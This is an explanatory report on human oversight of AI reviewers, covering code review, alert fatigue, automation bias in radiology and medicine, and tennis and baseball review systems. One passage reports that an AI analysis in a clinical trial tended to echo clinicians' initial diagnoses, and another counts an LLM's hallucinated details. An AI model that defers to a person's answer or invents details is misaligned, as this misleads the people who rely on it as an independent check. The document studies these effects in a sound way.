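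The same study contains 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed code written by an AI. In 872 of them (94%), the tool that reviewed the code had also written it. The study probably undercounts AI reviews of AI-written code, because the researchers could identify such code only when it came from an AI's account, and many programmers submit it under their own names.

An AI tool can catch some of its own mistakes on a second reading. Changes followed the opening comments in 30.9% of the conversations where AI reviewed AI-written code, compared with 24.5% where it reviewed human-written code. But the difference doesn't show that the changes fixed the most important errors. A model that misunderstood what the program was supposed to do may well repeat that mistake when it reviews the code, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers shared misunderstandings.

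A model from another developer is less likely to share the error, but only 56 of the 928 conversations involved two different tools, too few to show how much switching helps. A person can also write tests from the original requirements before seeing the AI's code, so that the tests reflect a judgement of what the program should do that neither the AI that wrote the code nor the one that reviewed it has influenced.

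## Why do people dismiss correct alerts?

People dismiss correct alerts largely because most of the alerts they see are wrong or tell them nothing new. Ignoring those is sensible, but the habit leads people to dismiss some of the few that matter. That may help explain why London arbitrators overruled correct AI recalls, why Kenyan clinical officers neglected parts of correct red alerts, and why programmers ignore valid review comments.

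People often dismiss correct alerts because of what is usually called alert fatigue, which can mean either overload or learned distrust. Overloaded people get more alerts than they have time to read. Distrustful people have learned from experience that alerts of this kind are usually wrong. Any cut in the number of alerts eases overload, but distrust should fade only if a larger share of the alerts are right.

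### Why most flags are false

False flags outnumbered true ones in the pharmacy experiment by Kim and colleagues because wrong decisions were rare. When errors are rarer still, even a much more accurate AI raises more false flags than true ones. The table shows the results for an AI that reviews 100,000 decisions and judges 99% of both the right and the wrong ones correctly. The last column gives the result for an AI that judges 95% correctly.

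| Wrong first decisions | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true | Same share for the 95% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,900 | 900 | 92% | 68% |
| 2,000 (2%) | 1,980 | 980 | 67% | 28% |
| 500 (0.5%) | 495 | 995 | 33% | 9% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 99 | 999 | 9% | 2% |

When people make fewer errors, the AI raises fewer correct flags, but the number of false flags barely changes. So the better people are at their work, the less reliable the same AI will seem to them. In the bottom row, someone who has received 50 flags from the weaker AI has nearly a 40% chance of having seen no correct ones.

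Head scans in Moscow show the same problem. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,409 scans from 67 hospitals where radiologists could consult an AI's results while writing their reports. Experts found bleeding inside the skull in 1,101 of the scans. The AI detected 96% of the bleeds, but it also reported bleeding in 293 of the 2,308 scans that had none. The paper gives this false-positive rate as 12.65%, compared with 0.17% (four scans) for the radiologists.

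The AI flagged 305 scans that the radiologist reported as clear, and these are the important cases for a reviewer. Only 12 of them had a bleed, so there were about 24 false flags for each true one. The AI's results were available to the radiologists, but the study doesn't show whether they rejected the 12 correct alerts or never looked at them.

The AI missed 45 bleeds and the radiologists missed 12, and Khoruzhaya and colleagues emphasise that they never missed the same one. If their errors were independent, we would expect only about 0.5 shared misses on average, so finding none is not evidence that the two are unusually complementary.

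### Overload or distrust?

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues looked for the causes of fatigue by counting repeated alerts among the about 1.6 million that 112 primary care clinicians in the New York area received. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and the rest were warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

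Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. But acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, which suggests overload. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. They count repeats as a form of overload, but also suggest that people adjust their response to how often an alert has proved useful, which is closer to distrust. The evidence was weaker for drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them.

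People did not seem to respond less to an alert simply because it had been in use longer. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had responses that peaked early and then declined. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients may have been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

Part of the link between repeated reminders and dismissals may exist because ignoring reminders causes repeats. A reminder about an overdue vaccine keeps coming back until somebody acts on it, so clinicians who ignore reminders will get more of them, and more repeats. The study observed clinicians without changing the reminders they received, so it cannot separate this effect from fatigue.

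Doctors at a Shanghai hospital accepted a large number of alerts when the problem was specific and easy to fix. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that pharmacists there rewrote a rule about children's doses of a nasal spray. Alerts about the spray's dose then rose from between two and four a month to about 3,000. Yet over the year, 85% of the prescriptions with this alert did not go ahead, compared with under 2% of those with an alert that the drug did not suit the diagnosis. The hospital may have enforced the two kinds of alert differently, but the spray alerts show that doctors don't always dismiss alerts when there are many of them.

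People can also distrust some alerts more than others. Sanford Health, a US hospital group, warns doctors when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors accepted 96% of these alerts when the patient had never had a prescription for such a drug, but only 25% when the patient had had one within the past 409 days. The doctors probably reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug, but long use of these painkillers can itself cause harm, such as stomach bleeding.

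Clinicians at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). The rate was almost the same whether or not the patient had received the drug before, and was still 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Physicians told the researchers that they often expect false alerts and pick a meaningless reason to get past them. Many of the overrides may still have been right, as only 10% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record.

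People can distrust alerts without feeling fatigued by them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said their hospital's alerts caused no fatigue because they were so ineffective that nobody relied on them.

### Most overrides are right, but some are not

An early review cited by Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. Recent figures vary even more: 37% for the painkiller alerts, 67% for all alerts at the Shanghai hospital and 98.9% for the allergy alerts in Alabama.

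A high override rate is appropriate when the alerts are wrong. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which experts considered between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. These judgements may be too generous, because they relied partly on the reasons clinicians gave. "Will monitor" could count as a good reason even if nobody then monitored the patient. All five studies that examined harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

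Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, checked 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department against the patients' records. Only 28 alerts were right for the patient, and physicians overrode 15 of them. The reviewers still judged 92% of the physicians' responses appropriate, because the physicians had also overridden 340 of the 354 wrong alerts.

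Physicians acted appropriately on 13 correct alerts but responded inappropriately to eight wrong ones. The reviewers could not judge the response to another six. The alerts may have corrected only slightly more errors than they caused. These figures don't describe the whole system, because the sample came from the 20 drug alerts that physicians overrode most often. The reviewers also did not agree closely with one another.

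Counting overrides from computer logs can also make alerts look more successful than they are. The logs recorded 182 of the 382 orders as changed after the alert, but in most of those cases the physician reordered the same drug within 48 hours.

Pharmacists responded very differently when most alerts were right. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, an LLM raised alerts on 77 prescriptions, about four-fifths of them correct. The two pharmacists accepted 66 alerts and overrode 11. Ten of those overrides were right, and the other caused their only missed error. But their greater trust also led them to accept five of the 15 wrong alerts, a much larger share than the Seoul physicians accepted.

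### When a further test can settle the question

Doubtful alerts are easier to act on when a further test can check them. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) asked 231 emergency physicians in Turkey to look for a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on 20 chest X-rays. Ten of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and in five of those ten it was hard to see. After answering, the physicians saw the AI's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan.

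Each physician judged all five difficult cases, and together they answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After the AI's alert, they chose to order a CT scan for 211 of these answers (62%). For the other 128, they ordered no scan, even though the alert was correct. The survey did not ask for a revised diagnosis, so some physicians may have dismissed the alert, while others may have accepted the AI's diagnosis but seen no need for a scan.

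Across all 20 X-rays, the share of answers favouring a CT scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. About a third of the new orders were for obvious cases, nearly all of which the physicians had already recognised. However, 30% of all answers were inconsistent, as when a physician reported a pneumothorax and then said the AI had made them drop the CT scan. Without those answers, the share rose only from 11.5% to 16.7%.

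The AI made no mistakes on these X-rays, so the study cannot show how many scans false alerts would cause. If an AI wrongly marked 50 of 1,000 X-rays and physicians responded as they did to the difficult cases, they would order about 31 unnecessary scans.

### Fewer alerts or better ones?

Raising the threshold for an alert removes false flags but also loses some true ones. If a stricter threshold loses a fifth of the true flags, people must accept the remaining true flags a quarter more often to correct as many errors as before, for example 50% of the time instead of 40%.

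The best evidence that removing irrelevant alerts can work comes from a trial in intensive care units, summarised in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). The units kept only the drug-interaction alerts that mattered in intensive care, and the number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. This is stronger evidence than a higher acceptance rate because it measures what patients received. But removing irrelevant alerts doesn't always restore much trust. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before it retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards.

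Ranking alerts by severity is meant to make the important ones stand out. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe interaction alerts with ranking and 34% without it. A rate of exactly 100% suggests they may have had no choice. In Shanghai, alerts stopped 1% of prescriptions at the "reminder" level, 54% at the "warning" level and 97% at the "mandatory" level. But doctors had to revise a prescription after a mandatory alert, so the 97% measures how well the block worked, not how carefully they read the alert. A block also prevents people from ignoring a false alert, so it suits only errors that are serious and easy to identify with confidence.

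Interrupting people only for grave errors protects their attention, but they will probably miss most of the alerts that don't interrupt them. The Shanghai reminders had almost no effect, and the Seoul physicians dismissed most alerts even though none required a response. Replacing an interruption with a passive note may therefore achieve little more than switching the alert off. For head scans, Khoruzhaya and colleagues suggest a compromise in which radiologists check the AI's flags in one batch at the end of a shift. That would avoid constant interruptions, but a patient with an overlooked bleed might wait hours for treatment.

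Removing repeat alerts is attractive because they are so common. In Alabama, 70% of the allergy alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received before, and Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of all its allergy alerts. The 52% figure is safer because it covers only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The 70% figure also includes earlier doses, one of which may have caused the allergic reaction. Even the 52% figure assumes that the later doses did no harm, which the researchers did not check.

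AI can also filter or replace older alerts. Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies of such systems. Some measured the number of alerts, and they reported reductions of 14% to 90%. Only two of the systems were in use, and nobody had tested any of them on data from another hospital.

One of the two, at an Israeli hospital, shows that such a reduction can also mean fewer changes to what doctors do. The old system raised alerts on 37% of prescriptions, and 5% of those alerts changed what doctors did. The AI raised alerts on 0.4%, and 43% of them led to changes. Per 10,000 prescriptions, that is about 197 changes from the old system and 17 from the AI. The AI's alerts were more often relevant, and many concerned problems that arose after the doctor had prescribed the drug, so it may be more useful as an addition to the old system than as a replacement.

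Other filters learn which alerts doctors usually override and hide them. One filter in the review could hide 54% of alerts while keeping at least 99% of those that people had acted on. But if doctors have been dismissing correct alerts, as in Seoul, the filter will learn to hide those too.

Software companies face the same choice with static analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Google has aimed to keep false alarms below 10% of the warnings from such tools, and it counts any warning that developers choose not to act on as a false alarm, even if the warning is correct. This protects developers' attention, but it can lead a company to drop correct warnings that developers tend to ignore. The limit is very strict when errors are rare. If 2% of decisions are wrong, an AI that catches 95% of the errors could wrongly flag only about one in 460 correct decisions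 and still meet the limit.

A service that must not lose correct alerts can have a second person review the overrides. At the Shanghai hospital, a pharmacist could review a prescription after the doctor had given a reason for ignoring a warning. Doctors accepted 160 of the pharmacists' 220 objections (73%), although they had already rejected the computer's. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports a similar acceptance rate of 79% at another hospital, but pharmacists there made a recommendation on only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, or about one in 30. A second review therefore moves much of the burden of false alerts from the doctor to the pharmacist.

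## Do people follow wrong AI reviews or trust AI's silence?

People do both. In experiments, wrong advice misleads even some very experienced doctors, and people reading medical images seem to find fewer cancers when software has left them unmarked. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer makes people harder to sway, but it can also make them less willing to accept correct advice.

### Automation bias and complacency

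People make an error of commission when they abandon a correct decision because of a false flag, and an error of omission when they let a mistake through because the AI raised no flag. Errors of omission are harder for a service to notice. A false flag leaves a record that someone can check later, but when the AI misses a mistake, there may be nothing to investigate until somebody is harmed.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on both kinds of error in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They distinguish automation complacency, which is checking less carefully because a system is also checking, from automation bias, which is following automated advice over better evidence. They explain both largely by where people direct their attention. Re-checking a system that has worked well for months almost never reveals a problem, so someone with several tasks shifts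 attention to the ones that seem to need it more. This is usually sensible, but it means nobody is checking when the system fails.

As this explanation predicts, the review found complacency when other tasks competed for people's attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not cure it. Automation bias affected both individuals and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. If that is right, reminding a busy radiologist to stay alert will achieve less than changing the order of work or reducing the workload.

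### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The best-known evidence on AI's silence comes from City University London. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 British mammogram readers 60 cases marked by an older detection program. Thirty of the women had cancer, including 20 whose cancers the researchers had deliberately chosen because the program had missed them. The program had marked nothing in nine of these 20 cases and only the wrong places in the other 11.

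The readers did so badly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the program.

| Type of case | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

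Readers with the program recalled fewer than half as many of the cancers it had not marked as readers without it did. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the images, but even excluding those, readers recalled 33% of the cancers with the program and 54% without it.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with the program also did nine points worse on cancers it had correctly marked, so its silence cannot explain that gap. Those readers may have been more reluctant to recall women. Subtracting those nine points from the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers leaves about 16 points as a rough estimate of the effect of silence.

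Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways the program's silence could mislead a reader. The reader may stop searching too early, or may notice something odd and decide it is harmless because the program has not marked it. Readers had instructions to examine the films before looking at the program's output, but they recorded only their final decision, so they could still drop an earlier suspicion.

Some readers did not notice how badly the program was performing. All the readers had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers, compared with two-thirds here. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

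### Why good readers may lose more

The earlier trial had 50 readers judge 180 cases each, both with and without the program, and found no average effect. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-analysed the data by reader skill and cancer difficulty. They measured skill as the share of cancers a reader recalled minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled, and difficulty as the share of readers who missed the cancer without the program.

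For the 44 less skilled readers, the program raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (margin of error 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more correct recalls in 1,980 readings. For the six most skilled readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct recalls in 90 readings.

A likely reason is that the program marked most of the easy cancers and missed most of the hard ones. Its marks help weaker readers catch easy cancers they overlooked, but a strong reader who would have spotted a hard cancer may be reassured by the absence of a mark.

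The result is only suggestive, because Povyakalo and colleagues set the dividing lines after seeing the data. The six readers who scored best without the program might also have scored somewhat lower on another attempt anyway. The researchers doubt that this explains much, because their measure of skill had no clear relationship with sensitivity.

### How far wrong advice sways people

Experience seems to protect people less against an AI's silence than against its wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, after giving them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

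| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not compare wrong advice with no advice, although they are often cited as evidence of how much harm a bad AI can do. Some of the gap between the columns is the benefit of good suggestions. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer, because some neighbouring categories lead to similar care. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than how a real product performs.

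*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Only nine readers took part, so one or two individuals could account for much of the difference between the groups.

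Skill seems to help people less when the AI misses a problem than when it marks a harmless spot. This may be because an expert can inspect a marked spot and recognise it as harmless, but has no marked spot to inspect when the AI misses something.

A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how physicians respond to wrong advice from an LLM. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 2025 and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

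Physicians offered sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered a set in which half contained errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The errors probably had a larger effect on the cases where they appeared, because the second group's scores also include three cases with sound recommendations. If that group did as well as the first on those three cases, its first-choice diagnoses were right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed recommendations.

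This trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it shows that flawed advice is much worse than good advice, but not how much worse it is than no advice.

Some of this deference may not be specific to AI. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. Replacing an AI reviewer with a human one would therefore not remove the problem.

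### Does deciding first protect people?

In all three experiments on wrong advice, people could see the AI's answer before reaching their own. In AI review, people decide first, so they have their own judgement to compare with the AI's.

An experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists tested this difference. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first seems to have made them more stubborn without making them better at judging when the AI was right. In the error formula, they accepted fewer true flags as well as fewer false ones, so whether deciding first reduces errors depends on how good the AI is.

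In experiments on finding rare cancers in mammograms, people missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the image before seeing the computer's marks than when the marks appeared with the image, without raising more false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them in only 34% of trials, so people may rarely use an optional check.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They gave 70 US clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with them, and could revise their answers.

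Clinicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI and 82% after revising their answers. Those who saw the AI first scored 85%, a three-point difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (margin of error 1 to 16).

The AI scored 87% on its own, so clinicians who moved towards its answers usually improved. If the AI were less accurate than the clinicians, the order that sways people more would do more harm, so this result doesn't mean AI should generally go first. The trial included no planted errors, so it cannot show which order better protects people from wrong advice.

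Among clinicians who answered first, revisions raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. This is encouraging for AI review, and a much better ratio than in the Nigerian clinics, where good and bad changes largely cancelled out.

In the trial, the clinicians' diagnoses also seem to have influenced the AI analysis that was meant to check them independently. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases to see whether the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the clinician had answered first, and in 3% when the AI had.

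An AI that leans towards the person's first decision will flag fewer of the errors in it, and its agreement will be weaker evidence that the decision is right. A service can avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the person's answer. The pill-recognition software already works this way, because it receives only the photograph. This is harder in code review, because the code being reviewed is itself the programmer's decision.

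Even real agreement can reassure people too much. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, so they could become more confident without finding anything new in the image.

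A service could at least stop radiologists from dropping a suspicion on their own because the AI did not flag the area. If a radiologist records a suspicious area before seeing the AI's output, the service can require a second person to agree before anyone dismisses it. This would address one of the two explanations for the City University results, but it would not help if readers search less carefully because they expect the AI to catch what they miss.

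### When the mistaken first opinion comes from AI

When people review an AI's work, researchers can directly compare how they treat its mistakes and a colleague's. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, asked four radiologists to act as second readers of images from 220 women, which contained 95 cancers. The first reader was either an AI or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random. The AI's marks looked the same as the radiologists', and the researchers revealed the source in a random half of cases.

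The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first opinion came from the AI, after adjusting for whether that opinion was right. This was mainly because the second readers rejected the AI's false positives.

Distrust of AI may not be the whole explanation, because some of the AI's mistakes were easy to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on harmless masses. The random disclosure of the source is a cleaner test. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not.

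Their scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, while they dismissed none that a human first reader had marked. But they knew that the mark came from the AI in only seven of the 13 cases, so the AI label does not seem to have caused the dismissals. Most of these cancers were small masses or subtle differences between the breasts.

Despite the doubled odds, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). The AI's specificity on its own was 71.5%, compared with an average of 84.5% for the radiologists, and the second readers did not correct all of the extra false positives.

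These radiologists behaved very differently from those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, possibly because they had learned different things about the AI beforehand. Sossavi and colleagues gave their second readers a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, whereas Dratsch and colleagues began their experiment with ten correct AI suggestions in a row. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

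### People also reject good advice

People can rely on AI too little as well as too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also wrongly treated the predictions as independent of their own information. Someone who makes both mistakes may ignore the AI too often when it disagrees and become too confident when it agrees.

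*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overrode 28% of the AI's correct advice and followed 61% of its wrong advice. At those rates, they would have been right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice. Rejecting correct advice led to more mistakes (20.8% of trials) than following wrong advice did (15.3%).

Critics can also object that researchers plant far more errors than real systems make. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main test cases used by Dratsch and colleagues, and half of the recommendations in the flawed set in Pakistan contained errors. By contrast, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (made-up details) in 6.5% of an LLM's responses. This is probably an underestimate, since it counts only hallucinations the cardiologists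 noticed. Assessments made with the LLM contained fewer errors overall.

This objection is weaker for flags than for silence. When errors are rare, most flags can be false even if the AI is usually right, so an experiment in which half the advice is wrong can be a realistic test of flags.

Experiments plant errors among the cases the AI leaves unflagged at rates far too high to represent real work. In the worked example with shared errors, about 1% of unflagged decisions were wrong, whereas a third of the unmarked cases in the City University experiment showed cancer. Real losses from trusting silence should be much rarer than that experiment might suggest. But the habit is also harder to break when losses are rare, because a person who trusts silence will nearly always be right.

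### Do training, confidence displays and explanations help?

There is little evidence on how much training helps. Flawed advice misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial even though all of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. But the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without removing it. Sossavi and colleagues briefed their second readers, but they also had no unbriefed group for comparison. The effect of telling readers that the marks came from an AI is better established, because the researchers randomised it.

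Showing people how uncertain the AI is could plausibly protect them from its mistakes, but the evidence is weak. The Michigan pharmacist trial included too few bottles that the AI had wrongly approved to show whether it does.

Explanations can help or mislead, depending on their form. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to receive no LLM support or one of three kinds of LLM output, and collected 2,020 assessments. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow incorrect advice. Radiologists can check each reasoning step against the image, whereas a list may seem thorough without giving any reason to prefer one diagnosis.

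*AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made people more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, while highlighting the relevant text had no clear effect. Highlighting may be riskier in medical images. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that physicians may rely too much on an AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray.

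*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also tested written explanations and more detailed breakdowns of the advice. These formats changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told correct advice from wrong advice. A service that tests a new kind of explanation should therefore measure how often people accept true flags and false flags separately, because if both rates rise together, the explanation has only made the AI more persuasive.

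## Do people decide differently when they know AI will check them?

Sports officials decide differently when they know AI will check them. Tennis officials called more close balls "in" once a camera system could publicly overrule them, and baseball umpires changed where they drew the edge of the strike zone. Neither group became measurably less accurate overall. There is little direct evidence on whether doctors, pharmacists and programmers would change in similar ways. In medicine, researchers have measured how doctors perform without AI after getting used to it, and how mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrides a correct AI flag, but these studies don't show whether expecting a check changes the first decision.

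When people know an AI will check their decisions, they may take less care because they expect it to catch their mistakes, or more care because it will expose them. They may also try just as hard as before but lean towards whichever error would cause them less trouble or embarrassment if it were reversed. That could change the kind of errors they make without changing the number.

### Tennis before and after Hawk-Eye

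*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions on men's professional tennis. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. The stadium screen shows the result, so the crowd sees when a wrong call is overturned.

Tennis is useful here because officials make the first call unaided and each call can be checked against a recorded measurement. In a hospital, nobody may ever learn that a scan was wrongly read as clear. Hawk-Eye measured every bounce, with an average error of 3.6 mm, whether or not anyone challenged the call. Some tournaments were already recording these measurements before players could challenge calls, so Almog and colleagues could compare officials' first calls in 109 matches without review and 589 matches with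 it.

The officials became more willing to call close balls in. Among balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, under a third of a ball's width, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed in by less than 20 mm, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Neither change is certain on its own (the margins of error are roughly 0 to 16 and −11 to 4), but the 14.5-point contrast between balls just outside the line and balls up to 40 mm inside it is unlikely to be due to chance.

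Almog and colleagues think officials wanted to avoid wrong "out" calls because reversing them causes more trouble. Reversing a wrong "in" call normally settles who won the point. But a wrong "out" call stops a rally that can't be resumed, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision too.

Officials' behaviour during matches gives this explanation some support. After a call was overturned, they tended to avoid repeating the same mistake, more so after a wrong "out" call than after a wrong "in" call. But that difference is smaller, and could be due to chance, after accounting for how officials respond when a challenge upholds their call.

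Officials may also have learned from Hawk-Eye that they had been calling too many balls out. Without review, they made about three wrong "out" calls for every two wrong "in" calls on balls within 100 mm of the line. With review, the two errors were almost equally common. The study cannot separate the effect of learning from a wish to avoid awkward reversals.

### Did the officials take less care?

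There is no sign that they did. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the rate of wrong first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, with a standard error of 0.8. The data are consistent with anything from about 2.7 points fewer errors to half a point more. Even half a point would be a relative rise of only about 4%. In the worked example under "When does a second check lower the total number of errors?", carelessness outweighed the errors caught only at a rise of about 45%.

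The effect varied with the type of shot. Officials' error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, where the ball is fast and the call is hardest. On the slower shots after the serve, it fell by 2.3 points for balls landing within 100 mm of the line, though this could be due to chance. Perhaps extra attention helps only when officials have time to use it. The study measured accuracy, not effort, so officials could also have tried harder without becoming more accurate.

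### When the shift makes review less valuable

If people change their first decisions when they know a review system will check them, an organisation deciding whether to buy one can't predict its remaining errors by subtracting those the system would catch from its staff's current errors. The table shows the difference this makes in tennis, using unadjusted figures for balls within 100 mm of the line.

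| Per 100 close calls | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First calls without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| First calls with review | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Errors left after review | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Errors left if officials had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |

If both kinds of error are equally harmful and correcting them has no downside, the officials' response to being checked makes review about 32% more valuable. But the response also left more wrong "in" calls uncorrected, and it makes review less valuable if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call.

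Suppose a wrong "in" call does ten units of harm and a wrong "out" call does one. The errors left after review then do about 46 units of harm per 100 calls, compared with 44 if officials had not changed how they made calls. Review is still worthwhile, because the figure without it is 64, but it prevents about 11% less harm than expected. Such a large difference in harm between the two types of error is rare in tennis but common in medicine, where a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. A medical service's total errors could therefore fall while its patients benefited less than expected.

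### How far to trust the tennis result

Tournaments did not adopt review at random. The matches without review came from only seven tournaments and nearly all were played earlier, so something besides review may have changed. Almog and colleagues found similar ball speeds and landing positions in matches with and without review, and a leading official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. When they compared only tournaments that appeared both with and without review, the 14.5-point difference fell to 10.2 points and could have been due to chance.

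Players also chose which calls to challenge, so many mistakes went uncorrected. Review corrected only 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls. The players' choices do not distort the rates of wrong first calls, because Hawk-Eye recorded the unchallenged balls too. But they do weaken the evidence from within matches, since players may challenge more often when the officials are making more mistakes than usual.

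### Baseball's first season of challenges

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it missed. The batter, catcher or pitcher can challenge the call, and a camera system then makes a binding ruling. The Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that 5,686 of the season's 10,557 challenges succeeded.

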